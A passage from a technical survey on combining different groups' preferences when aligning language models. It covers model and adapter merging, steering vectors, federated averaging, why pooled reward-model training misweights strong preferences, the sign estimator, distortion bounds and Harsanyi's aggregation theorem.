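To get a single model, developers can average the numbers inside the groups' models. Machine-learning papers usually call these numbers weights, but "parameters" avoids confusion with group weights. Let θ₀ be the starting model's parameters and θ_g those of the model trained for group g. The difference Δ_g = θ_g − θ₀, known as a task vector, records what training changed. The merged model has the parameters

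θ₀ + Σ w_g Δ_g

which equals Σ w_g θ_g because the group weights sum to one.

Averaging the parameters of fine-tuned models works, even though a network is not linear in its parameters, because fine-tuning changes them so little. For small enough changes, a model's logits vary roughly linearly with its parameters, so averaging parameters approximately averages logits. The result is close to the token-by-token geometric mean of the models' probabilities, but requires running only one model.

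In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, each on a different reward. They averaged the copies' parameters in many different proportions and kept the proportions that best matched a user's wishes. They hypothesized that a merged model would score at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores, and their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter language model supported this. They also compared the trade-offs from merging and from retraining on averaged rewards, using a measure for which lower is better. Retraining did slightly better on news summaries (0.340 compared with 0.367) and slightly worse on summaries of Reddit posts (1.186 compared with 1.176). The method depends on the shared starting point, and the hypothesis fails for models trained from scratch.

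Shi and colleagues prove that averaging models' parameters is not guaranteed to produce the best policy for the averaged reward. Their example uses a language model layer that compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of two matrices, Q and K. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves every product unchanged, so a model with −Q and −K behaves exactly like the original. But averaging the two models sets both matrices to zero, and the layer can no longer compare tokens. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much, but a similar problem regularly arises with a popular method for fine-tuning with limited computing resources.

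### Averaging low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and learns a compact update to some of the model's matrices. For a matrix W, the update is ΔW = BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension, called the rank, is small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 update to it needs only about 131,000 numbers. Developers can therefore store a separate set of these updates, called an adapter, for each group.

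The temptation is to average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, since that gives an adapter of the same size. Suppose that A and B are single numbers. One group's adapter has B = 1 and A = 1, and another's has B = −1 and A = −1. Both updates equal 1, so the groups agree completely and their average update is 1. But the averages of B and A are both 0, and so is their product. For two groups with equal weights and full matrices, averaging the factors gives

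¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

whereas the correct average is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). *PreLort* (2026) gives the general version of this comparison. The terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ combine half of one group's adapter with half of another's, and *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) points out that they correspond to nothing that any group learned. As *FLAME* (2026) notes, completely different pairs of factors can represent the same update, so two adapters may look unrelated even when they have the same effect.

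Averaging the products B_gA_g solves this problem, but the result no longer fits in a small adapter, because the average of n updates of rank r can have a rank of up to nr. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of keeping the rank at r. The first averages the complete updates and keeps only the r strongest components. The second rotates each adapter's factors to line up with those of a reference adapter, then averages the factors. The rotation leaves every individual update unchanged and can prevent the false cancellation in the example above.

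Updates still cancel when groups really disagree. If training for one group raises a parameter by 0.1 and training for another lowers it by 0.1, the equally weighted average leaves it unchanged. Unrelated updates don't cancel, but averaging n groups equally reduces each group's update to 1/n of its original strength. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) reports cosines of only 0.001 to 0.025 between updates from ordinary fine-tuning on different passages of text, so those updates were almost at right angles. They stored facts, though, and updates for preferences may overlap more.

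In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) measured that overlap for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness by computing the direction in which the parameters should move to improve each quality. The average cosine between pairs of directions was 0.51, so they were broadly compatible. The four directions did not all have the same sign on about 71% of the parameters examined, compared with the 87.5% expected if the signs were random.

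TIES-Merging, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends for values that may conflict, keeps only the larger changes in each model. At each parameter, it then finds the sign with the greater total magnitude and averages only the changes with that sign. This stops opposing changes from cancelling, but it also departs from the averaged target because it discards a group's change wherever that change has the other sign.

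### How well merging works

Kim and Lee trained one adapter for each of their four qualities and compared an equal average of the adapters with DPO on data covering all four. Their full method adds a sign vote, gives more influence to changes that point in a quality's preferred direction, and then trains the merged adapter further. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | Equal average of adapters | Full method |
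|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2 | 42.3 | 46.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.5 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2 | 42.9 | 44.5 | 46.2 |

The equal average beat DPO for all four models with only three quarters as many training updates, but it lowered some individual test scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accuracy on a test of following exact instructions fell from 39.7% to 34.9%. Much of the full method's lead comes from the training after the merge, since Kim and Lee attribute most of the recovery at that stage to ordinary DPO, based on their control experiments. That training also teaches the merged model to match the averaged logits of the four separate models, which brings it closer to the geometric mean.

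Sun and colleagues found that merging outperformed training on all the data together. They built sets of preference pairs by treating a larger model's answers as better than a smaller model's, and trained a separate adapter on each set. Merging these adapters with aligned factors raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 6.8 points on reasoning tests and 7.3 points on information-search tasks, which beat the best single adapter by 2.1 and 4.3 points. Joint training on all the sets did worse than the best single adapter, and training on one set after another left the model worse than before. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) likewise report that merging models trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness gave gains of 2% to 5% over mixing the data.

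Most of these experiments combine compatible preferences. An answer can be both honest and helpful, and the preference pairs of Sun and colleagues all reward better answers. The results therefore provide little evidence about merging models for groups like A and B in the earlier example, who want opposite amounts of detail, because no single answer can be both long and short.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, studied a harder trade-off, between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models at six balances, then tried to reach the midpoint between each neighbouring pair by averaging the two models' adapters. This helped fill the gaps, but it didn't consistently match models trained directly for the new balance. Neighbouring models already aimed at similar balances, so merging models from opposite ends of the range would probably be harder. Tsoi and Dönmez call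 merging a heuristic because it never evaluates the objective that the merged model should serve.

### Adding an averaged vector to the activations

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. To make a steering vector for detail, a researcher collects detailed and undetailed responses, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. While the model writes, the researcher adds the result v to the activations h of a chosen layer:

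h′ = h + αv

The number α controls the strength of the effect. The same subtraction of means can give a quick estimate of someone's preference vector, provided that the features come from the same layer of the shared model. But a preference vector only has to predict which responses a person will choose, so it may not work as a steering vector, which has to make the model write such responses.

If each group g has a steering vector v_g and a weight w_g, the averaged vector is Σ w_g v_g. Adding it at a layer shifts that layer's activations by exactly the weighted average of the groups' separate shifts. Later layers are not linear, so the output text need not be an average in any useful sense. As with parameter updates, opposite vectors cancel and leave the model unchanged, and unrelated vectors become weaker.

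In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested combinations of steering vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or frequent rhetorical questions, on two models. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 on how clearly it showed a trait and on how coherent it was. A single vector produced an average trait score of about 76 with Qwen2.5-7B and 72 with Llama3.1-8B. They then applied two vectors at once. In the table, "tuned average" means they multiplied each vector by its own best strength before averaging, and "equal-length average" means they scaled the vectors to the same length and then used one strength for both.

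| Method | Qwen: trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned average | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Equal-length average, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Equal-length average, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

If two traits worked best at different layers, the tuned method added each trait's vector at its own layer instead of averaging them. Every method tested lost between 16 and 40 points compared with using one vector, and those that kept more of the traits often produced less coherent text. With four vectors combined for summaries and emails, most methods left no visible trace of the traits.

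Part of the loss with four vectors comes from dilution. The researchers kept the overall strength fixed, so under the equal-length method each vector has half as much influence in an average of four as in an average of two. They suggest raising the strength as the number of traits grows, which means retuning the system for each combination. The benchmark grouped traits to suit one another, but steering vectors for groups of people with opposite tastes would be weakened by cancellation as well as dilution.

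*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines steering vectors, each the average of the differences in activations between paired contrasting examples. Across 36 kinds of behaviour, steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. Before averaging a group's preferences, developers could check whether the differences from its members' comparisons also point in similar directions. If the cosine similarity between them is low, the averaged vector may have erratic effects, although the check wouldn't reveal whether the cause was disagreement between people or a quality that no single direction can represent.

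### Averaging without collecting the comparisons

All the methods so far allow a developer to gather everyone's comparisons in one place. Federated learning is a way of training one model when the groups want to keep their data to themselves. Its standard algorithm, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. A server sends the current parameters θ to every group.
2. Each group trains that model for a while on its own data.
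3. Each group sends back its new parameters θ_g, but not the data.
4. The server replaces θ with Σ p_g θ_g, where p_g is group g's share of the data, and starts again.

If each group takes a single gradient step on all its data, the new average equals the result of one step on the pooled data, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. The procedure is then ordinary pooled training split across several places. If the groups train for longer between rounds, each model moves further toward what its own group wants, and every round ends in a merge like that of Rame and colleagues. Because p_g depends on the amount of data, groups that supply more comparisons have more influence, unless the server sets p_g by a different rule.

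In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used federated averaging to train a model that predicts how different groups will answer questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. They trained it on 60% of the groups and tested it on the rest. The federated version came within 5% of its final loss after 634 rounds, while the centralised version took 1,180 passes through the data. The federated version's predictions for new groups also scored about 4% higher, and both versions' scores were about equally even across groups. The difference in speed is hard to interpret because each federated round included six passes through every group's data. The centralised version also updated the model after each group in turn, so its disadvantage may come partly from that order and not from having all the data in one place.

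In PluralLLM, groups jointly train a predictor that learns a general way to infer preferences from examples, so this method also averages something other than preferences. The predictor reads some of a group's answers before predicting its answers to other questions, and can therefore give different predictions for groups that disagree. The training did not include the language model that people would talk to. Srewa and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a reward model for RLHF, but a developer who wanted one shared model would still have to decide how to combine the predicted preferences.

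Federated averaging with LoRA adapters also has the problem of averaging factors, and here it recurs in every round. *CFLoRA* (2026) finds that the resulting errors build up and slow or harm the training. Averaging full sets of parameters avoids these errors but requires each group to send far more data. Even if the groups keep their comparisons private, an attacker may be able to infer sensitive information from the parameters they share, as Srewa and colleagues note.

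## Does ordinary preference training recover the average?

The usual pooled fit, a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, does not in general match the average of the annotators' preference vectors, even with unlimited data. It can favour a response that people dislike on average. If the pooled fit did match the average, the four-step procedure would be unnecessary.

### A majority with little at stake

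Aouad and colleagues show the problem with two types of people and a single choice. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from a new option compared with the old one, and the other 30% lose 3. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so a model trained on the average reward should avoid the new option. But the developer sees only choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the people who gain choose the new option 73.1% of the time and the people who lose choose it 4.7% of the time. It therefore wins

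0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%

of the pooled comparisons. The score gap that best explains this win rate is +0.10, so training would push the shared model toward the new option.

The error comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A gain of 1 raises someone's chance of choosing the option by 23 points, from 50% to 73%. A loss of 3 is three times as large but lowers the chance by 45 points, only about twice as much, and no loss can lower it by more than 50. The option would win most comparisons even if the 30% stood to lose a million, because the other 70% alone would choose it in 51.2% of all comparisons. For small gaps the curve is nearly straight, so pooling does little harm when nobody feels strongly.

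### Who counts for less

When responses have several features, pooling can also change the direction of the fitted vector. Write d for the difference between the features of two responses, and suppose that d follows a normal distribution, centred on zero and equally spread in every direction. Aouad and colleagues prove that the pooled fit β̂ then satisfies

β̂ ∝ E[w(β)β]

where E is the average over annotators. The weight w(β) depends on the annotator's own vector and has nothing to do with the group weights w_g. It is the average of p(1 − p) over pairs of responses, where p is the annotator's chance of choosing the first response. This quantity is the variance of a yes-or-no choice. It is 0.25 when the annotator might as well toss a coin, and close to zero when the choice is nearly certain.

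The proof starts from the condition that holds at the best fit, E[σ(β̂·d)d] = E[σ(β·d)d]. If it didn't hold, some change to β̂ would improve the fit. For a normal d, Stein's lemma turns the average of a function times d into the average of the function's gradient. The gradient of σ(β·d) with respect to d is p(1 − p)β, where p = σ(β·d), so the condition becomes cβ̂ = E[w(β)β] for some positive number c.

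If each feature difference has a variance of 1, w is 0.207 for a vector of length 1, 0.151 for length 2 and 0.115 for length 3. Decisive annotators still have more influence than indecisive ones, but less than they would in a true average. Their influence is the length of their vector times w, and this never exceeds 0.40 however long the vector is. (If long vectors reflect careful reading and not strong feeling, the limit may be welcome.)

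When all the vectors have the same length, w is the same for everyone and the pooled fit points in the direction of the true average. The ten people in the earlier clustering example have vectors of length 2.2 or 3, and for them the pooled fit would be less than three degrees off. The error is larger in an example from Aouad and colleagues. Half the annotators have Ana's vector for detail and lists, (2, −1), and the other half have (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), so on average people like detail and are neutral about lists. But the second half have the shorter vector and therefore the larger weight. The pooled fit is proportional to (1, 0.23), which is 13 degrees off, and training on it would encourage lists.

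*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives an identity that doesn't require normally distributed features. It defines the impact of a vector β as the average of (σ(β·d) − ½)d over pairs of responses. Pooled training finds the vector whose impact equals the average of the annotators' impacts, weighted by how much data each supplied. Impacts level off as preferences grow stronger, so this is generally not the same as averaging the annotators' vectors.

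### The Borda count

Pooled training also has a close connection to voting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means a response's average chance of beating the others. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins. If the reward model can give every response any score, and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best fit satisfies

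Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

for every response a. The left side rises with r(a), so a response that wins more often gets a higher score.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how this ranking can differ from the average. In their example, three equally large types of people judge a short, a medium and a long summary:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
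|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Its Borda lead is tiny, so with an ordinary drift penalty, pooled training would barely favour it over the other two lengths, whereas training on averaged rewards would favour the short and long summaries.

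The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average does. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families. Most of them slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training on everyone's pooled preferences teaches the chatbot to leave out information that matters greatly to a poorer minority. But the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so the Borda count's difference from the average isn't always a fault.

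The result also depends on which responses the developer puts up for comparison, and how often. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the two other responses ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. They also estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136.

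In practice the two rules often agree, as they did in the Moral Machine study. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual cases, pooled training ranks responses correctly by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution. Tastes are rarely independent in this way, since someone who likes detail more than average will probably like most detailed responses more than average.

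### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a small change to pooled training, called the sign estimator, that recovers the direction of the average vector under weaker conditions. Ordinary training fits the vector to how often each response wins, while the sign estimator chooses the vector that makes the fewest wrong predictions about which response wins.

The example with Ana's vector shows why this can help. People choose a detailed answer with a list over a short plain one 73% of the time, but a detailed plain answer over a short one with a list only 61% of the time. The average score gap is 1 in both cases, but ordinary training fits the higher rate by giving lists a positive score. The sign estimator uses only which answer wins each comparison, and the detailed answer wins both.

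The method assumes that preferences are symmetric around the average: for every annotator with the vector β̄ + ε, there is another with β̄ − ε. Take such a pair of annotators and two responses. If the average score gap is m, the two annotators' own gaps are m + e and m − e for some number e. Their average chance of choosing the first response is

½[σ(m + e) + σ(m − e)]

When m is zero, the expression equals ½, because the curve is symmetric and the two annotators' deviations cancel. The expression rises with m, so the first response wins more than half the time exactly when its average score is higher. The average vector therefore predicts the majority's choice for every pair, and no vector can make fewer errors. The data single out one direction only if they also include closely matched responses that differ in many different ways, because lopsided comparisons don't distinguish between similar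 vectors.

Symmetry is a strong assumption when annotators fall into groups. Two opposed groups of equal size satisfy it, but groups of different sizes generally don't. The 70–30 example violates the assumption. The new option wins 53% of the comparisons there, so the sign estimator would make the same mistake as ordinary training. The sign estimator estimates the average over whoever supplied the comparisons. A developer who wants different group weights has to count some comparisons more than others, which requires knowing which group each comparison came from.

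In code, the sign estimator replaces the usual loss, −log σ(g), with a smoothed count of errors. If g is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, the new loss is

1 − σ(κg)

The researchers raise κ during training, which brings the curve closer to a sharp step between right and wrong predictions. This loss never exceeds 1, while the ordinary loss keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. The new loss is harder to minimise, and the guaranteed error shrinks slowly, roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The method also leaves the length of the average vector unknown, but that matters little for RLHF because multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the drift penalty by it.

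### A test with simulated people

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, they asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to the other. They used these probabilities to fit a vector of 2,880 numbers for each persona, using features from the last hidden layer of another language model. They treated the mean of the 200 vectors as the true average. Then they simulated individual choices and checked how well each method recovered that average.

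With 200,000 comparisons, the pooled fit was about 63 degrees from the true average and the sign estimator about 41 degrees. The pooled fit disagreed with the true average on about 12% of answer pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. This reduction is 29% in the paper's detailed results, although its text gives a figure of about 40%. An error of 41 degrees is still large, but it causes few disagreements, probably because real answers differ mainly along a small number of the 2,880 directions.

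The gap between the methods grew when the personas differed more. After the researchers multiplied the variance of the vectors by twelve, the pooled fit disagreed with the average on 18.2% of pairs, while the sign estimator disagreed on 11.2%. The original personas were fairly alike. On a typical pair, two personas' chances of preferring the first answer differed by about 10 percentage points. A single language model played all 200 personas, so real people may well differ more.

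The researchers also tried keeping track of who made each comparison. They used expectation–maximization to sort the simulated users into segments and fit a reward model to each. Two segments gave better results than pooling, but three and five gave worse results than two, and the sign estimator beat them all. The researchers suggest that each segment had too little data, or that the algorithm settled on poor solutions. Each simulated user had made only five comparisons, which is very little for telling people apart. A later version of the paper adds tests on real human-feedback datasets and reports that the sign estimator again predicted preferences more accurately than ordinary training and several methods that model groups explicitly.

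### Why no method always works

No method can recover the average from anonymous comparisons for every possible population. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any smooth relationship between rewards and choices, which includes the Bradley–Terry model. The sign estimator isn't a counterexample, because it works only for populations that meet its assumptions.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this missing information can cost. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a trained policy delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. Let G be the largest gap that any person can have between the scores of two responses. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

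(G/2) · (e^G + 1)/(e^G − 1)

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 for G = 1, 1.66 for G = 3 and 2.53 for G = 5.

The proof constructs a population whose choices give no information about which response has the highest average score. For G = 5, 1% of people score one special response 5 points above all the others, and the remaining 99% score it about 0.02 points below the others. These preferences balance exactly, so people split 50–50 on every pair of responses. If each person's scores are measured from their least favourite response, the special response averages 0.05 points and every other response averages about 0.02. But the data would look the same whichever response were special, so a developer can only guess, and with many responses the guess will almost always be wrong.

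Pooled RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a drift penalty, its worst-case distortion is at least about G when G is large. When the policy must stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with G. One score per response cannot match all the win rates in a divided population, so the fit is most accurate for the pairs that annotators compared most often. Keeping the policy close to the starting model may then restrict it to responses that annotators rarely compared with each other, whose relative scores are unreliable.

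Gölz and colleagues show that another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, gives the best possible guarantee. The method trains toward a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy within the same drift limit. Even with this guarantee, the policy could lose 60% of the achievable average utility when G is 5.

### Why aim at an average at all?

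Since the average is hard to learn, a developer might prefer a different target, such as the reward of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues argue that comparisons cannot define such a target. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change any of its choices, so a well-defined rule shouldn't change its ranking of responses either. Suppose response x gives two groups rewards of 2 and 0, and response y gives both groups 1. Judged by the worst-off group, y is better. Adding 2 to both of the second group's rewards makes them 2 and 2 for x and 1 and 3 for y, so x is now better, although everyone would still make the same choices.

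A weighted sum avoids this problem because the constant raises every response's total equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only combinations of the groups' rewards with this property. The averaged target β̄ is one of them, whatever the group weights. The proof doesn't determine which weights to use. Shirali and colleagues treat equal weight for each person as the natural default but call the choice a social and policy question. A developer with some other evidence of how well off each group is could define other targets.

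### Fitting first and averaging afterwards

In principle, the four-step procedure avoids the problem because it averages only after fitting. In the 70–30 example, separate fits with enough data would give score gaps of +1 and −3, and their weighted average is the correct −0.2. Gölz and colleagues similarly point out that distortion would fall to 1 if a developer could watch each person judge every pair many times.

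With few comparisons per person, however, the error comes back. Someone with a gap of −3 rejects the new option ten times out of ten about 62% of the time, and then no finite estimate fits best. A common fix adds half a choice to each side of the count before estimating the gap. These are the average estimates for the two types if everyone judges the same pair repeatedly and independently:

| Judgements per person | People who gain 1 | People who lose 3 | Weighted average |
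|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | −0.99 | +0.06 |
| 5 | 0.96 | −2.10 | +0.04 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −2.53 | −0.06 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −2.83 | −0.15 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | −3.00 | −0.20 |

With one judgement per person, all the estimated preferences have the same size, so averaging them only counts votes. With five judgements per person, the average still has the wrong sign. The strongest preferences need the most data, because when a person almost always makes the same choice, their choices are weak evidence of how strong the preference is. Real annotators rarely judge the same pair repeatedly, so their comparisons need to include some pairs they find hard to choose between and cover every feature that matters to them.

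Fitting one vector to each group's pooled comparisons needs less data per person, but it brings back the reweighting inside the group. The harm depends on how alike the members are. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning's guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. For a group whose members nearly all share a favourite response, the guaranteed distortion approaches 1 if the drift limit lets the policy always give that response. In a test based on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group labels. However, the paper's policy gives different groups different answers, so it doesn't produce a single target for everyone.

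Shirali and colleagues examine how useful less detailed records can be. A developer who knows only that the same person made two particular comparisons can estimate how much people's score gaps vary and correct DPO for that variation. The correction is approximate. It accounts for how widely preferences are spread but not for how lopsided they are, so in the 70–30 example it would still favor the 53% majority's choice.

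They also prove that a version of DPO can learn the average exactly if every type of person judges every pair, but only by discarding the pairs on which the types disagree. For example, if two types have score gaps of 1 and −3, both choose the first response 3.5% of the time and both reject it 25.6% of the time. The first response wins 12% of these unanimous judgements, which is σ(1 − 3), so the sum of the two gaps can be calculated from the win rate. With more than three types, no loss of this kind can use judgements that aren't unanimous and still learn the average exactly. In a test with a Llama-3-8B model and three simulated types who preferred different lengths, training on unanimous judgements raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model.

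To avoid wasting so much data, Shirali and colleagues recommend fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the comparisons before running DPO. This is close to the four-step procedure and requires training and storing several reward models. It also assumes the developer can learn each type's rewards accurately.

Other kinds of feedback can supply some of the missing information without long records for each person. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that rankings of three or more responses can reveal types that single pairwise choices don't. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose. It models a decision as evidence building up to a boundary, which it reaches faster when the preference is stronger. If that model holds, anonymous choices and response times together are enough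 to recover the population's average preference vector. However, annotators comparing long chatbot answers may spend most of that time reading, so the developer would have to separate reading time from deciding time.

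## What must be true of preferences for a centroid to represent a group?

Even an exact average can describe a group badly. A centroid represents its members well when their preferences meet six assumptions: everyone values the same features in an additive way, scores share a common scale, squared distance is the right measure of difference, members lie close together, the coordinates are not arbitrary, and preferences stay the same across prompts and over time. Real preferences probably violate all six to some extent. Some violations are easy to correct, but others require the developer to make a judgement that the data cannot settle.

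### One feature map and additive value

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) formally states the first assumption, that the linear reward βᵢ·φ(x) is exactly right for every person i, with the same φ. Each feature must therefore add a fixed amount to a person's score for a response, whatever else the response contains.

A reader who wants a numbered list only in a long answer breaks this rule. Suppose she scores a short plain answer 0, a short answer with a list −1, a long plain answer 1 and a long answer with a list 2. The list lowers a short answer's score by one point and raises a long answer's by one, so no single weight on lists can fit both. Adding a third feature that equals 1 only for long answers with lists solves this. Setting β = (1, −1, 2) then gives all four scores exactly, and averaging works as before. A neural feature map can include many such combinations.

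Averaging handles vetoes poorly because a person's choices don't determine how large a weight a veto should get. Suppose one member of a group of ten never accepts profanity, the other nine don't mind it, and all the other features together can change a score by at most 5. Weights of −10 and −1,000 on profanity describe her choices about equally well, because she almost never picks the profane response under either. But the group's centroid gets a weight of −1 in the first case and −100 in the second. With −1, the shared model will swear whenever doing so raises the rest of the score by more than 1, and with −100 it will almost never swear for anyone in the group. Developers can instead enforce vetoes as separate rules and average only the remaining preferences, but they then have to decide whose vetoes count.

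The feature map also has to record whatever the group cares about. Kang proves that a learner can find such a map efficiently only if the users' vectors together cover every direction that could change somebody's best response. When they don't, a broad class of learning methods keeps making mistakes, and the total loss grows without limit. This condition is slightly weaker than requiring the vectors to cover every dimension, because missing a feature that never changes anyone's best response does no harm.

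Annotators may also understand the question differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A centroid of their vectors averages the answers to three different questions. Repeating the question won't expose the problem, because each annotator may interpret it the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding out how annotators interpret the criteria, for instance by interviewing them, and then writing better instructions. If annotators understand the question the same way but still disagree, personalised models might be the better response.

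### A common scale

An average of scores makes sense only if one point means the same for every member, and fitted vectors don't guarantee this. If uᵢ is what person i values and sᵢ is how erratically they choose, their chance of picking the first response is σ(uᵢ·d / sᵢ), where d is the difference in features between the two responses. We can therefore estimate only the ratio uᵢ/sᵢ from their comparisons. If two people feel equally strongly about detail, one for it (uᵢ = +1) and one against it (uᵢ = −1), their true average is 0. But if the first chooses carefully (sᵢ = 0.5) and the second hurries (sᵢ = 2), their fitted weights are +2 and −0.5. The centroid is then +0.75, which favors detail only because the first person chose more carefully.

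There is some evidence that people judge more consistently when they feel more strongly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their "much better" judgements more reliably than their "slightly better" ones. If p is the chance of choosing one side, the chance of choosing the same side twice is p² + (1 − p)². Under the Bradley–Terry model, if all comparisons with the same label had the same score gap, the repeat rates would correspond to gaps of about 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better". "Much" would then be roughly twice "slightly", which is plausible. However, the study covered only 75 repeated comparisons, and it links one judgement to another without showing that a point means the same to two different people.

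An alternative is to rescale everyone's vector to length 1 before averaging, so that nobody gains influence by being decisive. This can change the result. The plain mean of Ana's, Ben's and Carla's vectors left the two necklace answers tied, but after rescaling, the mean is (0.30, −0.45) and the short answer wins, because Carla no longer counts for more than Ana.

Rescaling the vectors to equal length instead assumes that everyone cares equally, and it amplifies noise. Someone who clicks at random will usually have a fitted vector close to zero, which shortens the centroid but barely changes its direction. Rescaling makes that vector as long as everyone else's, so its arbitrary direction has more influence on the centroid.

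### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports adding up people's utilities but leaves open how to compare them. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A policy is a lottery in this sense, because it gives each response a probability. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility. Person i therefore has a utility function Uᵢ, and the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
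2. The preferences of a moral observer obey the same axioms, with a utility function W.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

It follows that W = Σ aᵢUᵢ + b for some numbers aᵢ and b. Premise 3 means W depends only on people's utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half puts W and every Uᵢ halfway between their values for the two lotteries, and the same holds for other proportions. Only a weighted sum of the Uᵢ plus a constant behaves this way.

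The premises allow some weights to be zero or even negative, as d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) note in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Ruling this out requires a stronger premise, that the observer favours any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. The weights are also not always unique. If two people have identical preferences, for example, only the sum of their weights matters.

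A deeper difficulty is that a person's choices determine Uᵢ only up to its zero point and unit. Multiplying Uᵢ by ten and dividing aᵢ by ten leaves W unchanged, so equal weights mean nothing until somebody fixes the units. d'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding an anonymity axiom, under which the observer is indifferent to swapping two people's utility levels, but this assumes that the levels are comparable. One of the economist Amartya Sen's main objections was that the weights depend on the utilities. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), he considered the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics.

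The averaged target has the same ambiguity. Doubling the length of a group's centroid has the same effect as doubling the group's weight in the sum, so equal group weights are fair only if the centroids' lengths are already comparable. Bradley–Terry scores, which come from how consistently people choose between two responses, also need not agree with Harsanyi's utilities, which come from choices between gambles.

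Mononen shows in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that both the utilities and the weights often have a unique solution when preferences depart from expected utility. This result has limited use here because RLHF maximises an expected reward, so for now a developer has to choose a scale and justify it.

### Squared distance or plain distance

In an ideal point model, the mean of people's favourite locations is the right summary only if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance. For n people with ideal points aᵢ and mean ā, the total squared distance to any point a is

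Σ‖a − aᵢ‖² = Σ‖ā − aᵢ‖² + n‖a − ā‖²

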